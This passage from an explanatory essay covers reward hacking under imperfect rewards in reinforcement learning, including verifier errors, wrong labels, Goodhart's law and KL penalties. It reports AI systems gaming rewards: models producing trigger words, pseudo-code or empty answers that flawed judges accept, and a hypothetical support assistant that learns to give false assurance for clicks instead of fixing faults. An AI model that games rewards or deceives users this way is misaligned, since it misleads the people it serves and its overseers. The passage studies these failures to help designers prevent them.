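The change of direction at zero is clear. The two rows with $J$ at 0.3 also show that false positives did more harm than false negatives, which the equation can explain. When a model gets most answers wrong, frequent false positives make the rewards vary a lot, and dividing by a larger standard deviation shrinks the useful signal. For a question that the model gets wrong 87% of the time, the equation predicts that learning runs at about 52% of the clean speed in the false-negative setting and about 23% in the false-positive setting. The measured gains were 40% and 23% of the clean gain. The close match may be partly luck, since an average over many problems needn't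 follow a formula for one.

The collapse in the last row is much faster than the equation predicts for such a small negative $J$. Rad and colleagues suspect that a failing model writes longer answers, some of which hit the length limit and score zero even if they were on track to be correct. That would make the real $J$ more negative.

The experiment doesn't settle the claim about fate, because the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped. Rad and colleagues say they are agnostic about where the curves would have ended. Their theory also has an important exception for training runs with a KL penalty, which is common and discourages the model from moving far from its starting point. The model then settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and a weaker reward signal leaves it closer to where it began. Random noise can therefore lower the final result however long training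 continues. Gupta and Joshi use this to explain why El Mansouri and colleagues found losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points from random flips, in runs of fixed length with such a penalty.

### Correcting for known error rates

If the designers know the error rates, they can undo the average effect of the noise. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, replace the observed reward $\tilde R$ with

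$$\hat R = \frac{\tilde R - \text{FPR}}{J}$$

For the "solved" button, the reward becomes (1 − 0.1) / 0.7 = 1.29 for a click and −0.14 for no click. Customers whose fault was fixed click 80% of the time, so a fix earns 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1 on average. A failure earns 0 on average, and both averages are the same as a perfect button would give.

This correction would fix the forecasts in the earlier example, turning 59% back into 70%. It helps much less with choosing between behaviours, because they were already in the right order. The corrected rewards are also more spread out, so the company would still need about 43 conversations of each type. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which would cancel the correction completely, so Cai and colleagues apply the correction after that step.

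This correction is unstable when $J$ is small, because dividing by $J$ magnifies the noise. It also requires both error rates, and the false positive rate is often hard to measure. Cai and colleagues therefore offer a second method, the forward correction, which needs only the false negative rate (FNR). It gives accepted answers a weight of FNR and rejected answers a weight of FNR − 1. With the button's FNR of 0.2, these weights are 0.2 and −0.8. Fixed cases then have an average weight of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and unfixed cases have 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7. The model learns by moving away from failures, on average in the same direction as with a perfect reward.

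Gupta and Joshi estimate the false negative rate during training by sending a random sample of rejected answers to a small language model for a second opinion. When they added false negatives that depended on an answer's format, the trained model scored 31.2 with the correction and 20.4 without it. When the errors came from real verifiers, the gain over an uncorrected rule-based reward was only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

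Both corrections assume that the error rates don't depend on the question or the answer. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that real verifiers break this assumption, for instance when a stock phrase makes a false positive more likely, and they treat their rates as averages.

### How many wrong labels are too many?

Verifiers also fail when the answer key is wrong. Two studies seem to disagree sharply about how many wrong labels a model can tolerate. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that results stayed close to those of clean training in most settings with up to 30% wrong labels. Alibaba's Qwen models kept their gains on maths and science with up to 70%. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) found no safe level, with losses growing from 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels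 to 9.8 points when every label was wrong.

Both studies used the model's own mistakes as wrong labels, so their different results can't be explained by one of them having used random errors. Rahman and colleagues drew 96 answers from the model for each question they wanted to corrupt, and made its most common wrong answer the new label. Zhu and Kang started with wrong answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had given in an earlier study. They rechecked these and removed 16.4% of the problems, mostly because the supposedly wrong answers were right.

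Labels like these are worse than random flips. When a question has a wrong label, the only answers rewarded are the wrong ones that match it, so $J$ for that question is minus the share of wrong answers that match. If half of them match, $J$ is −0.5 on the mislabelled questions and 1 on the rest, and the average $J$ across all questions stays above zero until two thirds of the labels are wrong. This threshold is rough because it assumes that what the model learns on one question carries over fully to the others.

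Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, found evidence that some learning carries over to mislabelled questions. When half of the labels were wrong, the model's most common answer to these questions became correct more often early in training, at about the same pace as on correctly labelled ones. Progress on the mislabelled questions later fell behind. The researchers used the early improvement to repair labels during training, replacing a label with the model's most common answer when that answer stayed the same and grew more frequent. This raised average scores on maths benchmarks by 3.6 to 3.9 points.

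They also distinguish wrong labels that the model can produce from those it can't. If no answer ever matches the label, every answer to that question earns zero, so the model learns neither a right answer nor a wrong one from it. Such labels only waste data, but this can lower scores substantially. With 800 training problems, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 44.5 on six maths benchmarks when 10% of the labels were of this kind and 36.1 when 50% were. It averaged 24.8 before this training.

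Rahman and colleagues found much more tolerance than Zhu and Kang did. Part of the disagreement is about wording, because a loss of a point or two can be described as "close to clean" or "not safe". The labels may also have differed in quality. Rahman and colleagues used an automatic checker to decide which answers were wrong, and a similar checker had mislabelled many correct answers in the data that Zhu and Kang cleaned, so some of the 70% may have been right.

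The two studies also differed in how wrong labels affected the training reward. In the runs by Zhu and Kang, the model earned 149% more reward on wrong labels than on clean ones, so its old mistakes were easier for it to reproduce than the correct answers. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, more wrong labels generally meant less reward. They had kept only questions that the model solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts, so it was able to solve every question, and the right answer was often more common than the wrong label. This probably made the model less likely to adopt the wrong labels, though neither study tested that directly.

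The effect of wrong labels also depends on the model. In the experiments by Rahman and colleagues, Meta's Llama models got worse with 50% wrong labels, and so did a Qwen model on graph puzzles, which are rare in training data. On maths, the Llama model's reward rose almost as fast however many labels were wrong, which suggests that it was memorising answers. After further training on maths texts and then on worked reasoning, a Llama model improved even with 70% wrong labels.

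Random flips do less harm than a model's own mistakes. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, which makes $J$ 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without flips. With 50% flips, $J$ is zero and the model learned nothing. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flips, even though $J$ was 0.4 and the theory predicts only a delay. A positive $J$ evidently does not guarantee success in practice.

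Good results for Qwen models also call for caution. Gupta and Joshi report that completely random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, nearly as much as the 29.1 points from correct rewards. A random reward contains no information about correctness, so the gain must have come from somewhere else, possibly contamination. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the same model could complete the text of more than half of them, which suggests that those problems were in its training data. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model.

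The best evidence on ordinary human error comes from another experiment by Zhu and Kang, who found mistakes in 372 of 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries. Five models trained on the corrected examples were 5.7 to 12.1 points more accurate than the same models trained on the originals. The forward correction of Cai and colleagues gave no consistent improvement on the uncorrected data. It had also failed on the maths labels, even when given the true share of wrong labels, presumably because a wrong answer key does not produce the kind of error the method assumes.

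### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

When a reward error depends on the answer, training can change how often the error occurs, because it changes which answers the model gives. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* with decimal sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a perfect verifier is easy to build. They added one type of error at a time and trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B.

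Random errors delayed learning but hardly changed the final result, as the theory predicts. A systematic false negative had the same effect. When the verifier rejected correct answers in a common mathematical format, the models stopped using that format and kept improving. Gupta and Joshi mention a stranger case from the same study, in which the verifier rejected every correct answer in English and a model learned to answer in Chinese. A false negative usually leaves some other form of correct answer that the verifier accepts, and reinforcement learning can find it. However, if the verifier rejects every correct answer to a whole type of problem, learning stalls.

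Systematic false positives were much more harmful. One verifier accepted any answer close enough to the correct one. By about step 50, nearly all wrong answers were close enough to pass, so almost every answer earned a reward. With almost no differences in reward to learn from, the models stopped improving, though they kept the skill they had.

Another verifier accepted any answer that contained a particular word. Among answers with that word, right and wrong ones earn the same reward, so $J$ is zero there and the reward does not favour correct arithmetic. When the word was "Certainly", the models opened with it and then mostly did the sum properly. When it was "python", they wrote Python-like code, which they could not run, instead of doing the sum, and then gave an arbitrary number. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6%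 with a perfect verifier.

The error rate at the start of training predicted these results poorly. Training could collapse completely even when the initial false positive rate was very low. Egashira and colleagues also found that accepting near misses on only one side of the true answer could cause a collapse, while accepting them on both sides, which allows strictly more error, caused only a plateau. How much extra reward the trigger for the false reward brought, and how often the model already produced it, mattered more. A word that triggered the false reward only half of the time did not add enough reward for the models to exploit it.

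Real verifiers have similar weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that tended to approve answers with a typical reasoning opener. After a model was trained against this judge, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of "Thought Process:". With another judge, 5 of 10 training runs on maths collapsed, mostly because the model learned to give empty answers, which the judge accepted.

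A systematic false positive is harmless if the model can't learn to produce it. In one study from the survey, unit tests for short Python programs passed some wrong programs. This inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20. The share of false positives didn't grow over 800 steps, so they acted much like random noise.

Relying on a single measurement of $J$ from before training is therefore risky. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. If it accepted 90% of the right answers from both models, $J$ would have fallen from 0.58 to 0.07. That measurement compared different models, and researchers have rarely tracked the same quantity during training, so Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring error rates on the model's own answers at the start and end of training.

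Using a perfect verifier at some training steps can help, but it may have to be used often. Gupta and Joshi report that in experiments by Egashira and colleagues, using one at every tenth step was enough that a run that would have plateaued was only delayed. To prevent a collapse, they had to use one at every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.

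## Why does a signal that usually accompanies the outcome stop doing so?

The "solved" button ranked the two repairs correctly because customers clicked wrongly at the same rates after both. A third behaviour is to assure the customer that engineers already know about the fault and that it will soon be resolved. This does nothing for the connection, so the only faults that go away are the 20% that clear up by themselves. But customers like hearing it, and 90% of them click "solved" whether or not the fault goes away.

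Suppose the assistant starts out choosing careful repair 49% of the time, quick repair 49% and assurance 2%, and training continues until it always does whatever earns the most clicks.

| | Starting mix | After full optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Careful repair | 49% | 0% |
| Quick repair | 49% | 0% |
| Assurance | 2% | 100% |
| Conversations that end in a click | 49% | 90% |
| Clicks that mean a fixed problem | 88% | 20% |
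| Problems fixed | 54% | 20% |

An engineer who checked the button before training would have been satisfied with it. A click meant a fixed problem 88% of the time, and $J$ was 0.67, almost as high as with the two repairs alone. Those figures were accurate, but they described the button together with a particular mix of behaviours:

$$P(\text{fixed}\mid\text{click})=\frac{\sum_b \pi(b)\,P(\text{fixed and click}\mid b)}{\sum_b \pi(b)\,P(\text{click}\mid b)}$$

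In the starting mix this ratio is 0.435 / 0.493, or 88%. Training changes the weights $\pi(b)$, so the ratio changes even though customers react to each of the three behaviours as they did before. The correlation between a reward and an outcome depends on the behaviours present when it was measured, and optimisation replaces those behaviours.

The damage also comes late. Under the simple update rule, the average push on a behaviour's preference is its probability times the gap between its reward and the average reward. At the start, this is 0.49 × (0.59 − 0.493) = 0.047 for careful repair but only 0.02 × (0.90 − 0.493) = 0.008 for assurance, because the assistant rarely tries assurance. So careful repair first displaces quick repair. If the steps are small, the share of fixed problems rises from 54% to about 68% before assurance takes over and the share falls to 20%. A company that checked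 the results early would see clicks and fixed problems rising together.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart said that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The more familiar wording, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, came about twenty years later. Neither version explains why the regularity collapses. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

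The regressional form needs nothing more than noise. If a measure equals the goal plus some random error, then choosing the highest score also chooses a favourable error, and the winner will usually disappoint. Suppose that the company has many versions of its assistant and telephones customers to find out which faults were really fixed. The true fix rates average 50%, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. The company makes about 40 calls per version, so chance adds an error with a standard deviation of 8 points. If both follow bell curves and the errors are independent of the true rates, the expected true rate $G$ of a version with a measured rate $m$ is

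$$E[G\mid m]=\mu+(m-\mu)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

where $\mu$ is the average rate. The fraction is 36 / (36 + 64) = 0.36. A version that scores 75% is therefore likely to fix about 50 + 0.36 × 25 = 59% of problems.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive this formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and point out that the expected true value always rises with the score, so more selection could never lower it if this were the only form of Goodhart's law. The company should still pick the version that scored 75%, but it should not promise anyone 75%.

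Manheim and Garrabrant call this form unavoidable, while *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest to beat, because Bayes' rule is enough. Both claims can be true because the shortfall will occur with any imperfect measure, but its expected size is predictable. Correcting for it can change which option looks best when some measurements are noisier than others. A version that fixed 8 faults out of 10 has a higher measured rate than one that fixed 260 out of 400, but the formula gives expected true rates of about 54% for the first and 63% for the second.

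However, the reassuring part of the result depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that if very large errors are common enough relative to very large values of the goal, the goal and the measure are negatively correlated among the top scores. As a rough example, if one version in a thousand has a logging bug that records every fault as fixed, a score of 75% still indicates a fairly good version. But without the bug, a score of 100% would be a five-standard-deviation event, so a version with that score almost certainly has the bug and is otherwise average. Its expected true rate is 50%, compared with 59% for the version that scored 75%.

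In the extremal form, selection moves into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Sometimes this happens because the designers fitted a model that was too simple to data from too narrow a range. Suppose an assistant that runs $k$ checks before suggesting a repair fixes $40 + 10k - k^2$ per cent of faults, because checks help but customers lose patience. If the company's records cover only zero, one or two checks, the fix rates are 40%, 49% and 56%. This is close to a straight line rising 8 points per check, so rewarding each check would seem sensible. But the fix rate peaks at 65% with five checks, and an assistant trained to run twelve would fix only 16% of faults.

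Sometimes a model is right for the observed range, but the relationship it describes changes outside that range. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds what they were built for. The relation between measured wind and storm damage therefore changes at the top of the scale, however carefully someone estimated it at lower speeds. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between the regressional and extremal forms to that between interpolation and extrapolation. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because the system's behaviour can change sharply as optimisation increases.

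The causal form arises when someone acts on the measure, or on something connected to it, instead of just selecting by it. Gao and colleagues use the length of a chatbot's answers as an example. Informative answers tend to be both better and longer, so length correlates with quality. But a system trained to write longer answers can pad them without adding information. A related problem in medicine is the surrogate paradox, where a treatment improves an early sign but harms the patient.

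Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish cases by what the action changes. It may change a common cause of the measure and the goal, as when a teacher drills general test-taking skills and the scores on two tests become less closely related. It may change a link in the causal chain between the measure and the goal, or it may change only the measure, as when a teacher alters the grades. Any of these can happen even if people correctly understood how the measure and goal were related beforehand. For example, wind speeds may correctly identify the best site for a windmill, but building a hundred windmills there slows the wind.

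The support log shows why acting on a signal differs from selecting by it. If a manager picks out past conversations that ended in a click, 88% of them will be real repairs, no matter how many the manager picks, because the old mix of behaviours produced all of those clicks. Training on the same clicks changes the mix, so the 88% may no longer hold.

In the adversarial form, another party with its own goals exploits a measure that someone is already using. A search engine might rank pages by the number of links to them, since good pages attract links. A spammer who knows this can buy links, and the search engine then ranks spam highly. The psychologist Donald Campbell similarly observed that the more social statistics count in decisions, the more people corrupt them.

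The optimiser can also create the conflict by offering a reward. The standard example is the cobra effect, named after a story that the British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Manheim and Garrabrant call the story "supposed", but the mechanism doesn't depend on whether it is true. The bounty gave people a reason to breed cobras, which nobody had thought about because nobody bred them before. A policy trained on a reward is more like the breeders than the spammer, because training favours any route to the reward even if the policy has no hostile goal.

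The forms often occur together, and the assurance example combines at least two. Assurance was rare in the starting mix, so optimisation moved into a region that the early figures hardly covered. Assurance also raises clicks without fixing the fault. Telling the forms apart is still useful because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. For example, ten times as many conversations would give the company more precise click rates, but it would still reach the wrong behaviour, and with more confidence.

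### What employers found out about paying for results

Employers had this problem long before anyone trained a language model. In 1975 the management scholar Steven Kerr published an article on the folly of rewarding one thing while hoping for another. One of his examples was universities, which want good teaching but reward research.

The problem is hardest when part of the job can't be measured. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to stop teaching curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of whatever the test covered, and thought a fixed salary would be better. The opponents' view was hard to represent in the economic models of the time, which usually included only one task for the worker.

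Holmstrom and Milgrom let the worker divide effort between tasks. Say that the employer can measure the first task but not the second, that an extra hour is worth $B_1$ on the first and $B_2$ on the second, and that each extra hour on the first displaces $d$ hours of the second. If the measurement is exact, and the worker does some of both tasks, the best bonus per hour on the first task is

$$\alpha = B_1 - d\,B_2$$

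If a measured hour is worth £10, an unmeasured hour is worth £15, and each measured hour displaces 0.4 unmeasured ones, the bonus should be £4. If it displaces 0.8, the formula gives −£2, and the employer should pay no bonus for useful work that it can measure perfectly. But if the tasks help each other, so that $d$ is negative, the bonus should be higher than £10. Separately, measurement error in this model makes part of the pay depend on luck, which lowers a positive bonus further if the worker dislikes risk.

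They also give conditions under which a fixed wage is best even if the worker doesn't mind risk. In their example, a building contractor can spend time on finishing quickly, which the homeowner can measure, or on working carefully, which the homeowner can't. A job done without care is worthless. The contractor is willing to work a certain number of hours without a bonus and doesn't mind how he splits them, so on a fixed wage he will follow the homeowner's wishes. Any bonus for speed, however small, makes an hour of speed pay better than an hour of care, so he spends all his time on speed. Real contractors presumably care somewhat about their work, so a tiny bonus would not have such a drastic effect, but the example shows why someone might choose not to use a good measure.

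There is some evidence that firms behave this way. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite fast-food chains, where franchisees pay at most 10% of sales in royalties and keep the rest, while managers of almost identical company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit incentive pay. A manager on a sales bonus might neglect the restaurant's long-term value because, unlike a franchisee, the manager would have no stake in it. The pattern fits the theory, although chains could have other reasons for paying their managers a salary.

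The fixed wage doesn't carry over well to machine learning. People on a salary still do some useful work out of habit, pride or fear of dismissal. But if a reinforcement learning system gets the same reward whatever it does, training leaves its policy roughly where it started. That may be acceptable if the system has already learned good behaviour some other way, such as by imitating people, but a constant reward can't teach it anything new.

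A measure can also fail because actions affect it and the goal in different proportions. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes performance measures by two properties, distortion and risk. Risk is the noise in the measure. A measure has little distortion if the actions that raise it most also raise the goal most.

Suppose an extra hour of diagnosis by a human support worker brings 3 more repairs and 2 more clicks, while an extra hour of soothing customers brings no repairs and 4 more clicks. If each hour is more tiring than the one before, at the same rate for both actions, a worker paid per click puts twice as many extra hours into soothing as into diagnosis. A larger bonus increases both amounts but doesn't change the ratio. If the effort cost of each action is half the square of the hours spent on it, even the best bonus for clicks produces only 20%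 of the net benefit that a bonus for repairs could.

Meanwhile, clicks and repairs could be almost perfectly correlated from day to day, because both are high when faults are easy and low when they are difficult, whatever the worker does. That correlation comes from the faults and shows very little about the effect of the worker's choices. By contrast, a measure that missed half of all repairs at random would be much less correlated with repairs but would still direct the worker to diagnosis. Averaging can remove that kind of noise, as with equal error rates, but it can't remove distortion.

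### Two definitions of reward hacking

Skalse and colleagues give designers a strict test for judging in advance whether a proxy is safe to optimise. They call a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward. If a set of policies contains no such pair, the two rewards are unhackable on that set, and no increase in proxy reward can reduce the true reward.

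"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" calls two reward functions unhackable if no change of policy raises the expected return under one while lowering it under the other. Its main result covers stochastic policies, which choose actions with probabilities, in any environment with finitely many states and actions. If two reward functions are unhackable on the set of all stochastic policies, then either one of them is trivial, meaning that it values every policy equally, or both rank all policies in the same order. So if neither the proxy nor the true reward is trivial, the proxy can be hacked whenever it ranks even two policies differently from the true reward.

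This is a strong requirement, because a signal can put individual behaviours in the right order and still be hackable. Suppose that in the support example, assurance irritates customers and only 10% of them click the button after it, whether or not the fault goes away. The click rates for careful repair, quick repair and assurance are then 59%, 38% and 10%, in the same order as the fix rates of 70%, 40% and 20%. But a policy that uses careful repair half of the time and assurance the other half fixes more problems than always using quick repair (45% against 40%) and gets fewer clicks (34.5% against 38%).

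The simplest version of the proof generalises this example. Measured by repairs, quick repair is as good as a blend of 40% careful repair and 60% assurance. Measured by clicks, it is as good as a blend with about 57% careful repair. Any blend between those two is better than quick repair by one measure and worse by the other. The rewards avoid this disagreement only if the two percentages match for every policy, in which case both rewards give the same ranking. Equal error rates with a positive $J$ achieve this.

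The result still holds if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal, or only those that are nearly deterministic (almost always choosing the same action in a given state). It holds for any set of policies in which all the probabilities can be adjusted slightly in every direction. But if the set is finite and at least two of its policies behave differently, every true reward has some non-trivial unhackable proxy, one that doesn't rank all policies the same. For example, if the assistant could only ever use one of its three behaviours, a reward for careful repair alone would be unhackable, although it gives quick repair and assurance the same value.

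Finding such a proxy can still be delicate. In one cleaning-robot example, the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, and a proxy that counts each room as 1 is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it scores the attic and bedroom together (worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone (worth 3). For infinite sets with no room to adjust in every direction, Skalse and colleagues give one example that allows an unhackable simplification and another that doesn't, and leave the general question open.

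The definition of hackability is arguably too strict, as the paper that proposes it acknowledges. It counts a reversal of any size, however unlikely it is to come up in training. It also treats a policy with low proxy reward and high true reward the same as the opposite case, although the former is often harmless. For example, it hardly matters that a dishwashing robot's reward would undervalue a solution to climate change, because the robot is unlikely to find one. The irritating-assurance button strengthens the objection. It is hackable, yet an assistant that maximises clicks on it ends up always doing careful repair, which is the best available behaviour. The original button, with its 90% click rate for assurance, is also hackable, but maximising clicks on it ends in disaster. The definition therefore gives a designer little help in choosing between the two.

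The argument for requiring unhackability is that nobody can predict which path training will take. A procedure that only ever raised the click rate could still, in principle, move from the half-and-half policy to quick repair and complete fewer repairs as a result. Unhackability rules this out for every path. Hackability only makes such a failure possible, and Skalse and colleagues say it is far from a guarantee of hacking. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues with hand-built proxies in nine settings, where optimisation led to reward hacking in five.

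In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) object that the strict definition excludes almost every proxy anyone would use. They say designers choose proxies by thinking about some ordinary range of behaviour, so their own definition needs a reference policy, such as typical human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy produces. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

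The first condition excludes rewards that were never reasonable. If a designer rewarded the exact opposite of the goal, the results would be bad, but it would be odd to say that the system had hacked the reward. The second condition sets a threshold below which it would have been better not to optimise at all. Both conditions still allow the proxy to be very wrong in situations that the reference policy rarely encounters, and reward hacking usually starts in those situations.

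One of their examples is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars influence many human drivers. The true reward is based on total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under ordinary driving. But the optimised cars block the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flows freely while the cars on the ramps never move. Average speed rises, and the true reward falls from about −2,280 to −57,380. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, where the proxy prioritised saving money on insulin, the true reward fell from −72,600 to −599,000. The same pattern appeared in all five environments they tested, including one with a language model. These were mostly known cases of reward hacking, so they show that the definition covers the cases it should, but not how common such cases are.

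With the starting mix as the reference policy, this definition counts optimising the original button as hacking, because the share of fixed problems falls from 54% to 20%. It doesn't count optimising the irritating-assurance button, which raises the share to 70%. The threshold is fairly lenient. A policy that fixed 55% of problems would pass, even though careful repair could have fixed 70%, and a poor reference policy would make the test even easier to pass.

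The correlation alone is also a poor guide to whether clicks will keep accompanying repairs. In the starting mix, clicks and repairs correlate at 0.67 when customers have the original button and at 0.69 when they have the irritating-assurance one. The two buttons differ only in how customers react to a behaviour the assistant uses in 2% of its conversations.

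## How far can an imperfect reward be optimised before the outcome gets worse?

Training on the original "solved" button first raised the share of problems fixed from 54% to about 68%, then lowered it to 20% by the end. A company that stopped at the peak would have gained a lot from a hackable reward. But the click rate rose throughout, so the company would have needed to check the repairs separately to know when to stop.

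### Sampling from the best of ordinary behaviour

Jessica Taylor (2016), in *Quantilizers*, proposed a simple way to optimise less. A quantiliser starts from a base policy, such as the behaviour of human staff. It ranks the policy's possible actions by proxy reward and picks at random from the best-scoring fraction $q$. When $q$ is 1 it copies the base policy, and as $q$ approaches zero it becomes an ordinary maximiser.

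For the support assistant, the base policy can be the starting mix of 49% careful repair, 49% quick repair and 2% assurance. Assurance gets the most clicks, followed by careful repair. The best-scoring half of the mix therefore contains all of the assurance, and the rest is careful repair.

| $q$ | Share of assurance | Conversations that end in a click | Problems fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 49% | 54% |
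| 0.5 | 4% | 60% | 68% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 65% | 60% |
| 0.05 | 40% | 71% | 50% |
| 0.02 | 100% | 90% | 20% |

The best value of $q$ is 0.51, which excludes only quick repair. If $q$ is below about 0.06, the assistant fixes fewer problems than it did before any optimisation. However, the company could work out these numbers only if it already knew that assurance doesn't fix anything.

Taylor's bound needs no such knowledge. A quantiliser never chooses a behaviour more than $1/q$ times as often as the base policy does, so for any harm that we can measure with a number of zero or more,

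$$E_{q}[\text{harm}] \le \frac{1}{q}\,E_{\text{base}}[\text{harm}]$$

Suppose that one conversation in a million under the base policy leads a customer to wipe a hard drive. Picking from the best-scoring tenth can raise that rate to at most one in 100,000, even if the company never anticipated this harm. False assurance increases by the full tenfold limit, from 2% of conversations to 20%.

The bound is much less useful if the base policy is itself unsafe. If human staff give dangerous electrical advice in one conversation out of 20, then at $q=0.05$ the bound allows it in every conversation. The bound also weakens quickly over a series of decisions. A system that quantilises ten decisions in a row at $q=0.5$ can make a harmful sequence 1,024 times as likely. Quantilising once over complete ten-step plans would at most double the risk, but the system would then have to rank complete plans.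 A quantiliser also can't discover anything that the base policy never does, which rules out many of the results people want from optimisation.

### The over-optimisation curves of 2022

Best-of-$n$, a method often used with language models, is a close relative of the quantiliser. It samples $n$ answers from the model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. No answer becomes more than $n$ times as likely as it would be in a single sample, so Taylor's bound holds with $n$ in place of $1/q$.

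Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how the true reward changes under best-of-$n$ and under reinforcement learning. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's comparisons of pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and tracked the gold score.

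They measured how far optimisation had moved the policy by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from where it started,

$$\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_b \pi(b)\,\ln\frac{\pi(b)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting, or reference, policy. Writing $d$ for the square root of this divergence, they found that the gain in gold score was close to

$$d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\ \text{ for best-of-}n, \qquad d\,(\alpha-\beta \ln d)\ \text{ for reinforcement learning}$$

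The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the reward model. In both formulas the gold score rises and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. The gold score peaked higher with larger proxy models.

The formulas also imply that best-of-$n$, which peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, loses its whole gain at twice that distance, while reinforcement learning loses it at about 2.7 times the distance of its own peak. With illustrative values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, best-of-$n$ peaks at about 1,400 answers per question and loses the whole gain at some 200 billion, so it is hard to over-optimise by accident. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit, because more training steps can keep moving the policy away from its starting point.

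Later experiments have reproduced the fall. Laidlaw and colleagues used a similar pair of reward models, and the larger model's score fell from 16.37 to 9.16 after unrestrained training on the smaller one. They also found that a policy could hack the larger model itself if they optimised hard enough. This is a problem for the 2022 method, because a rising gold score doesn't prove that people are still getting better answers.

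A common remedy is to combine several reward models, in the hope that they won't all make the same mistake. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, tried this on a chatbot, which improved only slightly on the reference policy. These later experiments support the general pattern that outcomes improve and then get worse as optimisation increases, but they don't test the particular formulas.

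### Penalties for moving away from a reference policy

The usual safeguard in RLHF is to subtract a penalty from the reward. The training then maximises

$$E_\pi[\hat r]-\lambda\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy for this objective multiplies each behaviour's original probability by $e^{\hat r/\lambda}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. A behaviour with a higher proxy reward gains probability, but one that was rare to begin with needs a large advantage before it becomes common.

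In the support example, a strong KL penalty ($\lambda=1$) raises the share of fixed problems from 54% to 55%. As the penalty weakens, the share peaks at about 57% with $\lambda$ near 0.25, then falls to 46% at 0.1 and 22% at 0.05. Even the peak is well below the 68% reached by the best quantiliser. A quantiliser uses only the order of the scores, but the KL penalty also responds to their size. Assurance gets a much higher score than careful repair, so it becomes common before the policy has dropped most of the quick repairs.

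Gao and colleagues found that, at a given distance from the reference policy, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score. In their experiments, it had much the same effect as stopping training early.

The penalty can fail much more badly if the proxy's errors have heavy tails, so that the chance of an error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size. Suppose that errors are independent of the true reward, and that the chance of an error larger than $x$ is $1/x^3$ for $x$ above 1. A policy could answer as the reference policy does except in one conversation out of 10,000, when its answer has an error above a million. Its average proxy reward would rise by about 150 and its average true reward wouldn't change, yet its KL divergence from the reference policy would be only about 0.003. If the errors instead followed a bell curve, a divergence of 0.003 could raise the average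 error by at most 0.08 standard deviations.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy, yet are no more useful than it. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, loosening the KL penalty improves the true reward. The three researchers also searched for extreme scores in existing reward models and found tails that looked light.

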